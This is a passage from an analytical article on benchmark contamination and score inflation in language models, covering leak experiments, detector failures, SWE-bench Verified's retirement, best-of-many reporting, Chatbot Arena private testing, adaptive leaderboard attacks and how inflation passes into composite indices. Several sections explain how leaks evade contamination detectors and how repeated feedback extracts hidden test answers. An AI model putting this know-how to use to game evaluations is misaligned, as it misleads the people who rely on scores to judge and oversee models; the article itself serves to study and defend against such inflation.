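| AIME25 | 30 | 21.7 | 40.0 | 18.3 | 6.8 |
| AIME24 | 30 | 29.2 | 40.0 | 10.8 | 9.2 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 34.0 | 44.5 | 10.5 | 6.5 |
| AMC23 | 40 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Average | | 42.5 | 53.3 | 10.8 | 8.8 |

The gains from the full leak are very unequal. The AIME25 score almost doubled, from 21.67% to 40.00%, while AMC23 stayed at 77.50%. The clean version's 5,000 extra clean examples probably helped it on AMC23 about as much as the leak helped the other version. With equal clean data, AMC23 gained the most of all six benchmarks, so a leak can still raise a score that is already high. Some of the tests are also very small, which makes the averages much more reliable than the figures for single benchmarks. One question on AIME25 is worth 3.3 points, so its gain of 18.3 points amounts to five or six questions.

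Wrong solutions may not have prevented a gain. QwQ-32B failed 43% of the Minerva questions in all 64 attempts, and for those questions Wang and colleagues used one of its wrong solutions. The Minerva score still rose by 10.5 points.

Wang and colleagues also report a version that trained on 1.2 million clean examples and averaged 61.18%. The leak therefore produced more than half the improvement that came from 80 times as much clean data, and the contaminated model scored higher than this version on GPQA Diamond and Minerva Math. Wang and colleagues call the whole gain from the leak inflation, but some of it may be real skill, because worked solutions to more than 1,200 hard problems are also useful training data. Separating the two would require testing on fresh problems.

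Leaking the questions during reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded only for a correct final answer, made no clear difference. The average was 39.7%, against 40.5% with clean questions only. The run was short, so this doesn't rule out an effect in longer runs.

### What detectors miss

Most contamination detectors rely on a model being more confident about material it has seen. Loss, the simplest detector that Wang and colleagues tested, averages the log-probability that the model assigns to the words of its own answer. Another, LiRA, divides this average by the same quantity from a reference model trained on similar data. Wang and colleagues scored each detector by its AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen leaked question a higher contamination score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would score 50%.

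Right after the half leak, LiRA reached 89% and Loss 75%. After a short run of 156 reinforcement learning steps on clean questions, LiRA fell to 72% and Loss to 51%. Wang and colleagues traced the drop to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer. They argue that clipping raises the model's confidence more on unseen questions than on leaked ones, which shrinks the difference between them. In a 64-step run, Loss fell to 61% with clipping and only to 73% without it.

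Detectors did even worse when models that could already reason well were trained on leaked questions at the end of their training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 48% to 60% on the six benchmarks after training on half of their questions. Across four such models, LiRA's average was between 52% and 66%, and most other detectors were close to guessing. The models had become more confident about both leaked and unseen questions, so there was little difference to detect. On general-knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, which need less reasoning, the Loss detector still reached 76% for one model. But for mathematics, science and code, a clean result from these detectors is almost no evidence that a reasoning model is uncontaminated. LiRA also needs a reference model with similar training data, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model.

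### Dose, model size and forgetting

Reinforcement learning hid the leak much better than it removed the advantage. Before it, the half-leaked Qwen model was 8.8 points ahead of its clean counterpart. After both had the same clean reinforcement learning, it was still 5.0 points ahead. (Wang and colleagues put the remaining inflation at 7.1 points, but their clean model for that comparison had no reinforcement learning.)

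The effect of leaks early in training can fade much further. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed questions from seven benchmarks into the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. Some questions appeared 4, 12, 32 or 144 times, and others were left out. The table gives accuracy for the smallest and largest models, each trained on about 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter, the recommended amount under the "Chinchilla" scaling rule.

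| Parameters | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 92% | 95% |

Four copies added 6 points for the small model and 16 for the large one. More clean data reduced the advantage. With 12 copies, the small model had an advantage of 18 points on leaked questions at twice the Chinchilla amount of data, and no measurable advantage at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. The timing of the copies also mattered. When Bordt and colleagues put all the copies near the beginning of training, further training on five times the Chinchilla amount of new, clean text removed the effect of even 144 copies. Some of the advantage remained when they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text.

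*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicated most of this but still found a significant effect of 144 copies after training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, so "wiped out" may be too strong when the number of copies is very high. Bordt and colleagues inserted four copies of four benchmarks partway through training a larger model, OLMo-7B, and accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Many modern models train on more than ten times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, so a few stray copies early in training probably have little effect on their scores.

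Test items must appear more times in the training data to raise scores on long written answers than on multiple choice. Schaeffer and colleagues found hardly any gain in accuracy on MATH with up to 10 copies. A multiple-choice model only has to assign the right option a slightly higher probability than the others, whereas a model that writes out a memorised solution has to follow it for hundreds of words without straying. The models in the study had at most 344 million parameters, and larger ones may need fewer copies.

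Leaks late in training are the bigger worry because little training follows to dilute them. The ZebraLogic puzzles were in data for one of the last stages. Spiesberger and colleagues tested a late leak by replacing 500 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples with reworded MuSR puzzles. After ten passes through the data, three models were tested on MuSR items whose duplicates they had never seen, and they scored 10 to 11 points higher than counterparts trained without the leaked puzzles. This result doesn't estimate how inflated real MuSR scores are, because the researchers based the number of leaked puzzles on how often MBPP exercises have duplicates in Olmo's data, where they found no duplicates of MuSR.

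### Why a leaked item separates models less well

An item discriminates well if able test-takers are much more likely than weak ones to get it right. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) describes the three-parameter version of item response theory, which adds a guessing parameter *c* to the slope and difficulty:

*P = c + (1 − c) · σ(a[θ − b])*

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* the item's difficulty, *a* its slope and σ the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch index. The guessing parameter is the chance that someone gets the item right even though it is far too hard for them. A leak works like an increase in *c*. Suppose a model recalls the answer with probability *r* and otherwise has to solve the item as before. Its chance of success becomes

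*P′ = r + (1 − r)P*

For an item with no guessing, this is the first formula with *r* in place of *c*. For example, a weak model might solve an item 27% of the time and a strong one 73%. If both recall the answer 60% of the time, their success rates rise to 71% and 89%, and the gap between them shrinks from 46 points to 18. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses the same factor in its model of how benchmarks lose value, multiplying an item's discriminating power by 1 − *z*, where *z* is the item's exposure to leaks and tuning.

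The factor is right only if all models recall the item equally well, and Bordt and colleagues' results suggest that they don't. If the able model recalls the answer 80% of the time and the weak one 20%, their chances of answering correctly become 95% and 42%. This 53-point gap is wider than before the leak, so the item looks excellent in a statistical check although it partly measures memory. If only the weak model has seen the item and recalls it 60% of the time, it gets 71% against the able model's 73%, and the item barely separates them.

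### Whether easy items leak more

Esposito and Zhang also claim, without presenting data, that leaks concentrate on easy items, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate. Spiesberger and colleagues' results support the claim for reworded duplicates. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one, and all the simple exercises in MBPP did. This makes sense, because many people independently write similar simple exercises. Models also tended to score higher on the items that Balepur and colleagues found online, but this is weak evidence that easy items leak more, since a leak makes an item look easier than it is.

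When someone copies a whole test, the hard items leak along with the easy ones. About half of ZebraLogic ended up in Olmo's data at once, without anyone selecting the easy puzzles. Benchmarks built from public material are similarly exposed at every level of difficulty.

Even where easy items leak more often, they may not cause most of the inflation. By the formula above, a leak adds *r*(1 − *P*) to the chance of success. With *r* at 60%, an item that the model already solves 90% of the time gains 6 percentage points, and one that it solves 10% of the time gains 54. A leaked hard item can therefore raise the score as much as nine leaked easy ones. Recall may be less reliable for hard items, though, because many have long solutions, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that accuracy on memorised problems drops as solutions get longer. Still, it would be unwise to assume that leaks have little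 effect on scores for hard items.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems from public Python projects. The model receives a description of each problem and the code before the fix, and it passes if its change satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty problems from an older set. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and gave two separate reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

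One reason was faulty items. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test, for example, imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description doesn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify, and the other 5.1% had various faults. The sample contained only difficult problems, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If none of them could be solved without leaked information, an uncontaminated model could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

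The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, taken from Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description doesn't call for. The model's written reasoning mentions that Django added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models over up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. Given a fragment of a problem description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix from little more than the problem's ID.

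This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't establish how many they had seen or how much their scores rose as a result. OpenAI concludes that progress on the benchmark increasingly reflects exposure to it. That is plausible, but a handful of examples isn't enough to show it.

Faulty tests lower scores and leaked fixes raise them, but the two effects don't cancel out. A test that requires an arbitrary name lowers the score of an able model that has never seen the fix, while a model that has memorised the fix can supply the name and pass. On such items, a weaker model that has memorised the fix can outscore one that is better at programming.

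OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. That is encouraging, but failing to elicit memorised text is weaker evidence than eliciting it, because a model can benefit from leaked items that it can't recite.

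## How tuning raises scores without leaked items

A developer who keeps every test item out of the training data can still inflate a score by training on tasks that resemble the benchmark, testing many versions of a model and reporting the best result, or letting scores from the same test set guide development for months. Some of this tuning makes models better, so it is harder than with leaked items to tell how much of the gain is inflation.

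### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) uses "training on the test task" for any practice that brings knowledge of a benchmark's tasks into training. Some developers mix question-and-answer data into the text a model first learns from. Google and Meta chose the training text for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which mixtures did best on benchmarks. A model can learn how a multiple-choice test works from such data without seeing any of the test's questions.

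To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which are models that nobody has yet trained to follow instructions or chat. They used GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They split the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention such practices. Newer models often use more computing power, so the comparison had to allow for that:

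*A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r*

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computing power used in training, *c* is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and *r* is the accuracy of guessing. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so *θ* is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. The training used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models gained far more than the newer ones, and the newer models' remaining advantage was small and not statistically significant.

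A second experiment makes it unlikely that the newer models had simply seen leaked items and that so much extra training hid the difference. Two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, are usually run without showing the model the answer options. The test checks which option the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead under this method, but a large one appeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, which lists the options. When they tested MMLU without listing the options, the lead there disappeared. Leaked questions can't easily explain a lead that depends on the format. The newer models were mostly better at multiple choice and had little more knowledge.

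The extra training also changed the rankings. On GSM8K, models moved by 7.7 places on average, and one moved by 21. The apparent progress since November 2023, measured by the best accuracy at each level of computing power, shrank to about a sixth of its original size. This reduction applies to efficiency, not to all progress, because models that used more computing power still scored higher after the adjustment.

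*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the idea of equal preparation to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Benchmarks that had ranked the models differently now largely agreed. The table of scores also became essentially "rank one", which means that multiplying one number for each model by one number for each benchmark reproduces almost all of it. This supports summing up a model in a single number, since it suggests that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from unequal preparation. But these scores measure what a model could do with further training, and most buyers use the model as it comes.

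### Reinforcement learning and familiarity

Developers now do much of their tuning with reinforcement learning, and *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) tested whether familiarity explains those gains too. Its method of preparing models equally needs almost no training data. The model is first trained on one question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's own questions without the answers. It generates 32 solutions to each benchmark question and is rewarded for each solution that agrees with the most common result. This teaches the model what the task looks like without revealing which answers are right.

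Several research groups fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B for mathematical reasoning and reported scores averaging 27 points above the base model's. The gap nearly vanished after all the models went through the same practice. The initial gap was larger for a small Llama model, whose base version scored 0.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, while a fine-tuned version scored 50.0%. After practice, the base version scored 40.5% and the fine-tuned version 46.3%. The base version evidently had much of the mathematical ability already, and it first scored 0.6% mostly because it failed to answer in the expected way.

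Some of that narrowing may come from the test settings. The scores before practice are from the original papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the later ones, and the fine-tuned Llama model lost almost four points despite its extra practice. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, were an exception and kept their lead, so their tuning seems to have added real skill. The mathematics experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters. The method also doesn't suit programming, because two correct programs rarely look the same and a majority vote can't identify them.

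A model can score too low on a test because the test is unfamiliar. MedGemma-3-4B, a small medical model from Google, rose from 69.4% to 86% on a test of hospital diagnosis after practice. Part of the gap between two models' scores on a benchmark may therefore arise because one developer prepared for the benchmark and the other ignored it.

The same kind of tuning now extends to agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 command-line training tasks and compares them with 3,251 items from existing benchmarks, looking for exact copies, near-copies and similar meaning. Those benchmarks include Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench, and the Artificial Analysis index uses versions of both. Such a check is good practice against leaks, but training tasks can pass it and still closely resemble the test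 in format and content.

### Reporting the best of many variants

A score can rise even if the model doesn't change at all. Suppose a developer has *k* variants of a model, all with the same true score *μ*, and each measured score differs from *μ* by random noise with standard deviation *σ*. If the noise is normally distributed and independent, the highest of the *k* scores is on average

*E[max] = μ + σ · mₖ*

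where *mₖ* is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Variants tested (*k*) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *mₖ* | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.51 |

For example, if ten variants would each solve 60% of all problems of a certain kind, their scores on a benchmark of 500 such problems have a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 60 + 1.54 × 2.2 = 63.4%, although all ten variants are equally good. On a benchmark with 30 items, such as AIME25, the standard deviation is 8.9 points and the highest score will be about 74%.

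The bonus is usually smaller, because variants of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same items. If their scores have correlation *ρ*, the noise that separates them is *σ*√(1 − *ρ*). With a correlation of 0.5, the bonus on the 500-item benchmark falls from 3.4 points to 2.4.

Real variants also differ in ability, so part of the gain is real. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the same as the noise, the top scorer among ten will be about 4.8 points above the average variant, and about 2.4 of those points will reflect greater ability. Picking the top scorer is therefore a sensible way to choose a model, but reporting the score used to choose it inflates the result. A second test on new items would remove the inflation.

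### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's Elo-style rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that a few companies could test many variants there in private and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release and ten from Google, but none from academic laboratories. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

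To measure the benefit, they entered two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B. One was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with models from four other companies or laboratories in between. The margins of error were about 21 points, so a gap this large is unsurprising. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the formula above gives a bonus of 17 points for the best of ten identical copies and 22 for the best of 27. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

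The paper also simulates the effect but reports inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Both gains are well above what noise of 11 points would produce. If the simulated ratings were about as noisy as the real ones, most of the gain must come from variants that users actually prefer, so that part isn't inflation.

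LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in a statement that it invites all providers to submit more models, and that it isn't unfair if some submit more than others. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of favouritism if every company knew about the option. But the statistical problem remains, because the highest of 27 noisy ratings is too high on average, even if everyone may enter 27 variants. New votes on the published model should gradually reduce the error.

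Developers with access to the Arena's data can also train models on the test task. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on three mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons against a Llama model of similar size. With 30% Arena data it won 42.7%, and with 70% it won 49.9%. Its MMLU scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively, so the training didn't help there. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains don't generalise. But MMLU is a poor check of this, because a model can learn to write answers that people prefer without learning more facts. It would be better to test the model with a new group of users who ask different questions.

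### Learning from repeated scores

Keeping a benchmark's items secret doesn't fully protect it, because every published score reveals a little about them. Suppose a test has 1,000 hidden yes-or-no questions, and someone who knows none of the answers submits 400 random answer sheets. About 200 of the sheets will score above 50%, and those will average roughly 51.3%. The person then makes a final sheet that answers each question the way most of those 200 sheets did. The small advantages add up, and the final sheet scores about 64%. On new questions the same person would still score 50%.

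In 2015, Blum and Hardt proposed a defence called the Ladder, which is the starting point for *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026). The leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the best score is 50% and the margin is five points, the 400 random sheets will most likely produce no feedback, because their scores have a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. The margin also limits total feedback, since the best score can rise by five points at most ten times between 50% and 100%.

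To score *k* submissions accurately when each may depend on earlier results, a test needs a number of items proportional to √*k* in the worst case. With the Ladder, the number only has to grow with log *k*. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √*k* by ten but only doubles log *k*.

Blum and Hardt also suggested that a leaderboard that publishes every result can have much the same effect as the Ladder if researchers respond mainly to clear improvements over the previous best. This would explain why models' relative progress largely held up when researchers collected fresh test data for well-known image benchmarks, even though accuracy changed. It would also explain why a review of more than 100 Kaggle competitions found little severe overfitting to the leaderboards.

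### When users may choose the weights

The Ladder works because only a new record changes the feedback. Allouah and Duchi asked what happens when a benchmark has several criteria and users may weight them as they like. In one of their examples, three models arrive one after another, with these error rates (lower is better):

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Equal weights | All weight on criterion 2 |
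|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Second model | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Third model | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

On a leaderboard with fixed equal weights, the third model sets no record, so it triggers no feedback. If users can put all the weight on criterion 2, this model becomes the best by 30 points. With more criteria, a submission can be the best for somebody in many more ways, and each one gives developers new information about the hidden items.

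Allouah and Duchi prove that this freedom makes the required test size grow exponentially with the number of criteria. For any fixed number of criteria, the required size still grows only with log *k*. But once the number of criteria is of the order of log *k*, the requirement is back at √*k* and the Ladder's advantage is gone, even if the leaderboard names only the winner for each weighting. If the weights are fixed, however, the number of criteria makes no difference. If users may look at only one criterion at a time, the advantage disappears only when there are roughly as many criteria as submissions.

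A composite index with fixed weights would therefore be relatively safe if its makers published only the total. But Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis also publish scores on individual benchmarks, so anyone can calculate a total with different weights. These scores help buyers but also give developers more detailed feedback to tune against. The theorem's constants are unspecified, so it doesn't show whether nine evaluations or 59 benchmarks are enough to cause trouble.

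Allouah and Duchi also attacked four real collections of benchmarks, using stored results. They picked two existing models and created thousands of random rules for choosing which one answered each question. They then combined the promising rules into a final one by majority vote, much as with the answer sheets above. In one version, the attacker saw only new records in the total score. In the other, the attacker saw the task-by-task scores of every submission that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task. The score gap in the table is the 90th percentile, over 250 trials, of the largest difference between the best published score and the best score on fresh items. A false winner is a final submission that ranks first on the reused items but not on the fresh ones.

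| Collection | Score gap, totals only (points) | Score gap, task scores (points) | False winners, totals only | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 | 6.4 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 | 10.5 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 | 4.6 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 3.5 | 11.9 | 61.2% | 100% |

The final submission never ranked first on the fresh items. These attacks used 2,048 random submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than the 27 variants that Meta tested. Allouah and Duchi do not determine how often the problem arises in ordinary development. For benchmarks with public items, though, a developer can run the test in-house as often as it likes and see the result on every item, which is more feedback than either attacker had.

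### When tuning is real improvement

Training a model on many programming tasks may well make it better at programming, so a higher score can reflect real improvement even when the training data resembles the test. Researchers can check by measuring whether the gain carries over to tasks that require the same ability but that nobody tuned for.

In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers, some of them at Apple, ranked web documents by their similarity to examples from chosen benchmarks and kept the top 10% of the text for training. They compared three models with 7 billion parameters each. One was trained on text selected to resemble ten standard "core" benchmarks, another on text selected to resemble 39 other benchmarks, and the third on text selected by DCLM-Baseline, an existing general-purpose filter. For the core benchmarks, they selected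 documents using examples kept separate from the test items and filtered the web text for overlap with those items. For the 39 others, they used every available example, including test items. Including test items probably made little difference, because using the core test items to select documents in a smaller run changed the core average only from 62.3 to 62.4.

| Training data chosen to resemble | Average on the 10 core benchmarks | Average on the 39 others |
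|---|---|---|
| The 10 core benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| The 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| General filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The first model would rank first by 1.5 points on an index of the ten core benchmarks, but last by about two points on an index of the other 39. Most of its lead over the general filter is therefore specific to the benchmarks it targeted. The second model's gains carried over better to benchmarks it hadn't targeted. On the ten core benchmarks, it scored 1.7 points more than a model trained on unfiltered text, about half the 3.2 points gained by targeting those benchmarks directly. The general filter isn't an untuned baseline, however, because its makers also refined it by checking benchmark scores.

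Gains from narrow targeting carried over to other benchmarks much less. In another of the smaller runs, data chosen to resemble PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, produced the best PIQA score (82.6%) but only 27.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Data chosen to resemble all ten core benchmarks gave 81.3% on PIQA and 48.9% on MMLU. When the researchers added the 39 other benchmarks to the target one at a time, performance on the core ten hardly improved with the first five additions, then rose steadily. This suggests that tuning for a broad, varied index is more likely to produce real improvement than tuning for a narrow one, at least for models of this size.

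Which gains count as carrying over depends on the construct the benchmark is meant to measure. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses "exam-oriented competence" for the ability to produce correct answers under fixed formats and marking rules. If MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge, skill at multiple choice inflates the score. But learning to follow instructions and finish an answer in the requested form helps users with almost any task, so a buyer has good reason to count it as an improvement.

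For recent models, some of the most direct evidence comes from changing the tasks slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports results from MaxxBench, which alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE. Scores fell by 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points. A programmer who could do the original tasks should manage most of the altered ones, so drops of this size suggest that the original scores overstate the models' ability. Memorised solutions and narrow tuning could both cause such drops, so the results don't show which is responsible. Some of the altered tasks may also be harder, and testing models released before DeepSWE on both versions would help to show how much harder.

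## How score inflation passes through the weights

Leaks and tuning raise scores on particular benchmarks, and the rule that combines those scores determines how much of the increase reaches the index. To follow it through, one can split a model's score on benchmark *j* into three parts:

*yⱼ = A + Uⱼ + Fⱼ*

Here *A* is the model's general ability, in percentage points. *Uⱼ* is specific to the benchmark and covers the model's real strengths and weaknesses there, plus ordinary noise. *Fⱼ* is inflation. The formula leaves out the benchmark's difficulty, which affects every model alike. An evaluator sees only the total. Kearns (2026) argues that judging whether a benchmark reliably indicates a capability requires modelling the results and the capability separately, because problems such as contamination can distort the results.

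### Inflation in a weighted average

If the weights add up to 1, a weighted average of these scores is

*I = Σ wⱼyⱼ = A + Σ wⱼUⱼ + Σ wⱼFⱼ*

so the inflation of the index is the last sum. Under the weights in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, 20 points of inflation on FrontierCode, which has a weight of 15%, add 3 points to the index. The same 20 points on GDP.pdf, with a weight of 5%, add 1 point. If every component is 20 points too high, the index is 20 points too high as well.

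Neighbouring models near the top of that index can be a single point apart, and a model with 3 points of inflation overtakes every uninflated model that is less than 3 points ahead. Inflation affects the ranking of two models, A and B, through the difference between their inflation, Σ *wⱼ*(*FⱼA* − *FⱼB*).

One leak can also raise the index through two components. The hypothetical model in the table of index components answers 50% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, gets 30% wrong and declines 20%. Suppose leaked answers let it correct two thirds of its errors. Its accuracy, which has a weight of 10%, rises from 50% to 70% and adds 2 index points. Its hallucination rate falls from 30/50 to 10/30 and adds another 1.3 points, for a total of 3.3.

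AA-Briefcase behaves differently because its Elo rating comes from comparisons between models. A boost that all models share, including the reference model GPT-5.5, leaves the win rates and ratings unchanged. If only newer models get the boost, it counts in full towards their index scores, and 400 extra Elo points add 3 points to the index.

### When averaging helps

People often defend composite indices on the grounds that errors in single benchmarks average out. That is true of errors that are unrelated to each other. Suppose an index has *K* benchmarks with equal weights. On each of them, inflation varies between models with variance *s²* (the square of the standard deviation), and *p* is the correlation between the inflation on any two benchmarks. The variance of the average is the sum of *K* variances and *K*(*K* − 1) covariances, divided by *K²*:

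*[K·s² + K(K − 1)·p·s²] / K² = p·s² + (1 − p)·s²/K*

Adding benchmarks shrinks only the term with *K* in it. With a standard deviation of 10 points on each benchmark, *s²* is 100. If the inflation is independent (*p* = 0), averaging ten benchmarks cuts the variance to 10, and averaging 59 cuts it to 1.7. If *p* is 0.5, averaging ten benchmarks cuts the variance only to 55, and averaging 59 cuts it to 50.8. Averaging just two benchmarks with independent inflation would cut it to 50.

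With unequal weights, Σ*wⱼ²* replaces 1/*K*. It is 0.115 for the ten components of the Artificial Analysis index, so for independent inflation they are equivalent to about 8.7 equally weighted benchmarks. The unequal weights therefore make little difference, and the main question is how large *p* is.

The formula covers only differences between models. If every model gains the same amount on every benchmark, *s²* is zero, but adding more benchmarks will not remove the inflation.

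A worked case shows what this does to an index as a measure of ability. Suppose there are ten benchmarks, and ability, the specific part and inflation each have a variance of 100 on every benchmark. Suppose also that the specific parts are independent of each other and that inflation is unrelated to ability. Averaging leaves the variance of ability at 100 and reduces that of the specific part to 10. The correlation between the index and ability is then

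*r = √(100 / [100 + 10 + variance of the average inflation])*

The last column of the table gives the chance that the index puts two randomly chosen models in the right order, assuming normal distributions.

| Inflation | Variance left in the index | Correlation with ability | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.95 | 90% |
| Independent (*p* = 0) | 10 | 0.91 | 87% |
| Partly shared (*p* = 0.5) | 55 | 0.78 | 78% |
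| Fully shared (*p* = 1) | 100 | 0.69 | 74% |

Independent inflation distorts the index little here, even though it is as large as the real differences in ability on each benchmark. But at *p* = 0.5, the index ranks more than a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order. Even a thousand benchmarks couldn't raise the correlation above 0.82, because half of the inflation's variance would remain.

Shared inflation is also hard to detect from the scores. In this example, two benchmarks without inflation correlate at 0.50. Independent inflation lowers the correlation to 0.33, which an attentive index maker might notice. With *p* at 0.5, the correlation is (100 + 50)/300, which is 0.50 again, but part of it now comes from the shared inflation.

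### Is real inflation shared?

*p* is likely to be positive for two reasons. A developer usually has one policy for filtering test items out of its training data, so a lax filter lets in items from many benchmarks. Training on a test format also helps on every benchmark that uses that format. For example, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, which together make up 25% of the Artificial Analysis index, both consist of command-line tasks.

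Some evidence comes from comparing open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. The blog post *How far behind are open models* used nine benchmarks with public data and eight with private data. On each benchmark, it measured the number of months between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model matching it, with scores usually taken in steps of 5 percentage points. Open models were about four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. This pattern would follow if developers of open models tune harder for public tests or filter them out of training data less carefully. In that case, the same group of models would have inflated scores on many public benchmarks at once.

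The comparison has several weaknesses. The two sets contain different tasks, and all the benchmarks in the post's "reasoning" category are private, so the gap may partly reflect open models being worse at reasoning. Evaluators of private benchmarks sometimes run open models through outside providers, whose versions may perform slightly worse. Some of the private benchmarks aren't fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, and ARC-AGI items have been run through companies' servers. Both exposures would favour closed models and make the gap look larger than it is. The difference is still large enough to take seriously.

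The Epoch index agrees better with the public benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that the best open models have lagged behind the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026. It also acknowledges evidence that developers of open models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, so the index may understate the gap.

### When inflation depends on ability

The worked case assumed that able and weak models have equally inflated scores on average. In practice, inflation could rise or fall with ability. It may rise because larger models remember leaked items better, as Bordt and colleagues found. But weak models have more wrong answers that contamination could correct, so inflation may instead fall with ability, as it would if open models really do have more inflated scores.

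In the version with *p* = 0.5, if models' average inflation correlates with their ability at +0.5, the index's correlation with ability rises from 0.78 to 0.89. The ranking improves, but the score gaps between models become less accurate, with a real gap of 10 points appearing as 13.7 points on average. If inflation instead correlates with ability at −0.5, the index's correlation with ability falls to 0.66 and the 10-point gap shrinks to 6.3 points on average.

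In an extreme case where inflation was always a fifth of a model's ability, the ranking would be correct, but every difference between scores, including measured progress, would be 20% too large.

### One inflated model in the Epoch index

The Epoch index has no fixed weights, but a least-squares fit produces something similar. If the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes stay the same, inflation changes a model's estimated capability by roughly

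*ΔC ≈ Σ g_b F_b / Σ g_b²*

where *F_b* is the inflation on benchmark *b*, and *g_b* is how many percentage points the expected score rises for each extra index point. For a model with a capability of 145.4, *g* is 5.25 on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML, according to the curves that Epoch AI publishes.

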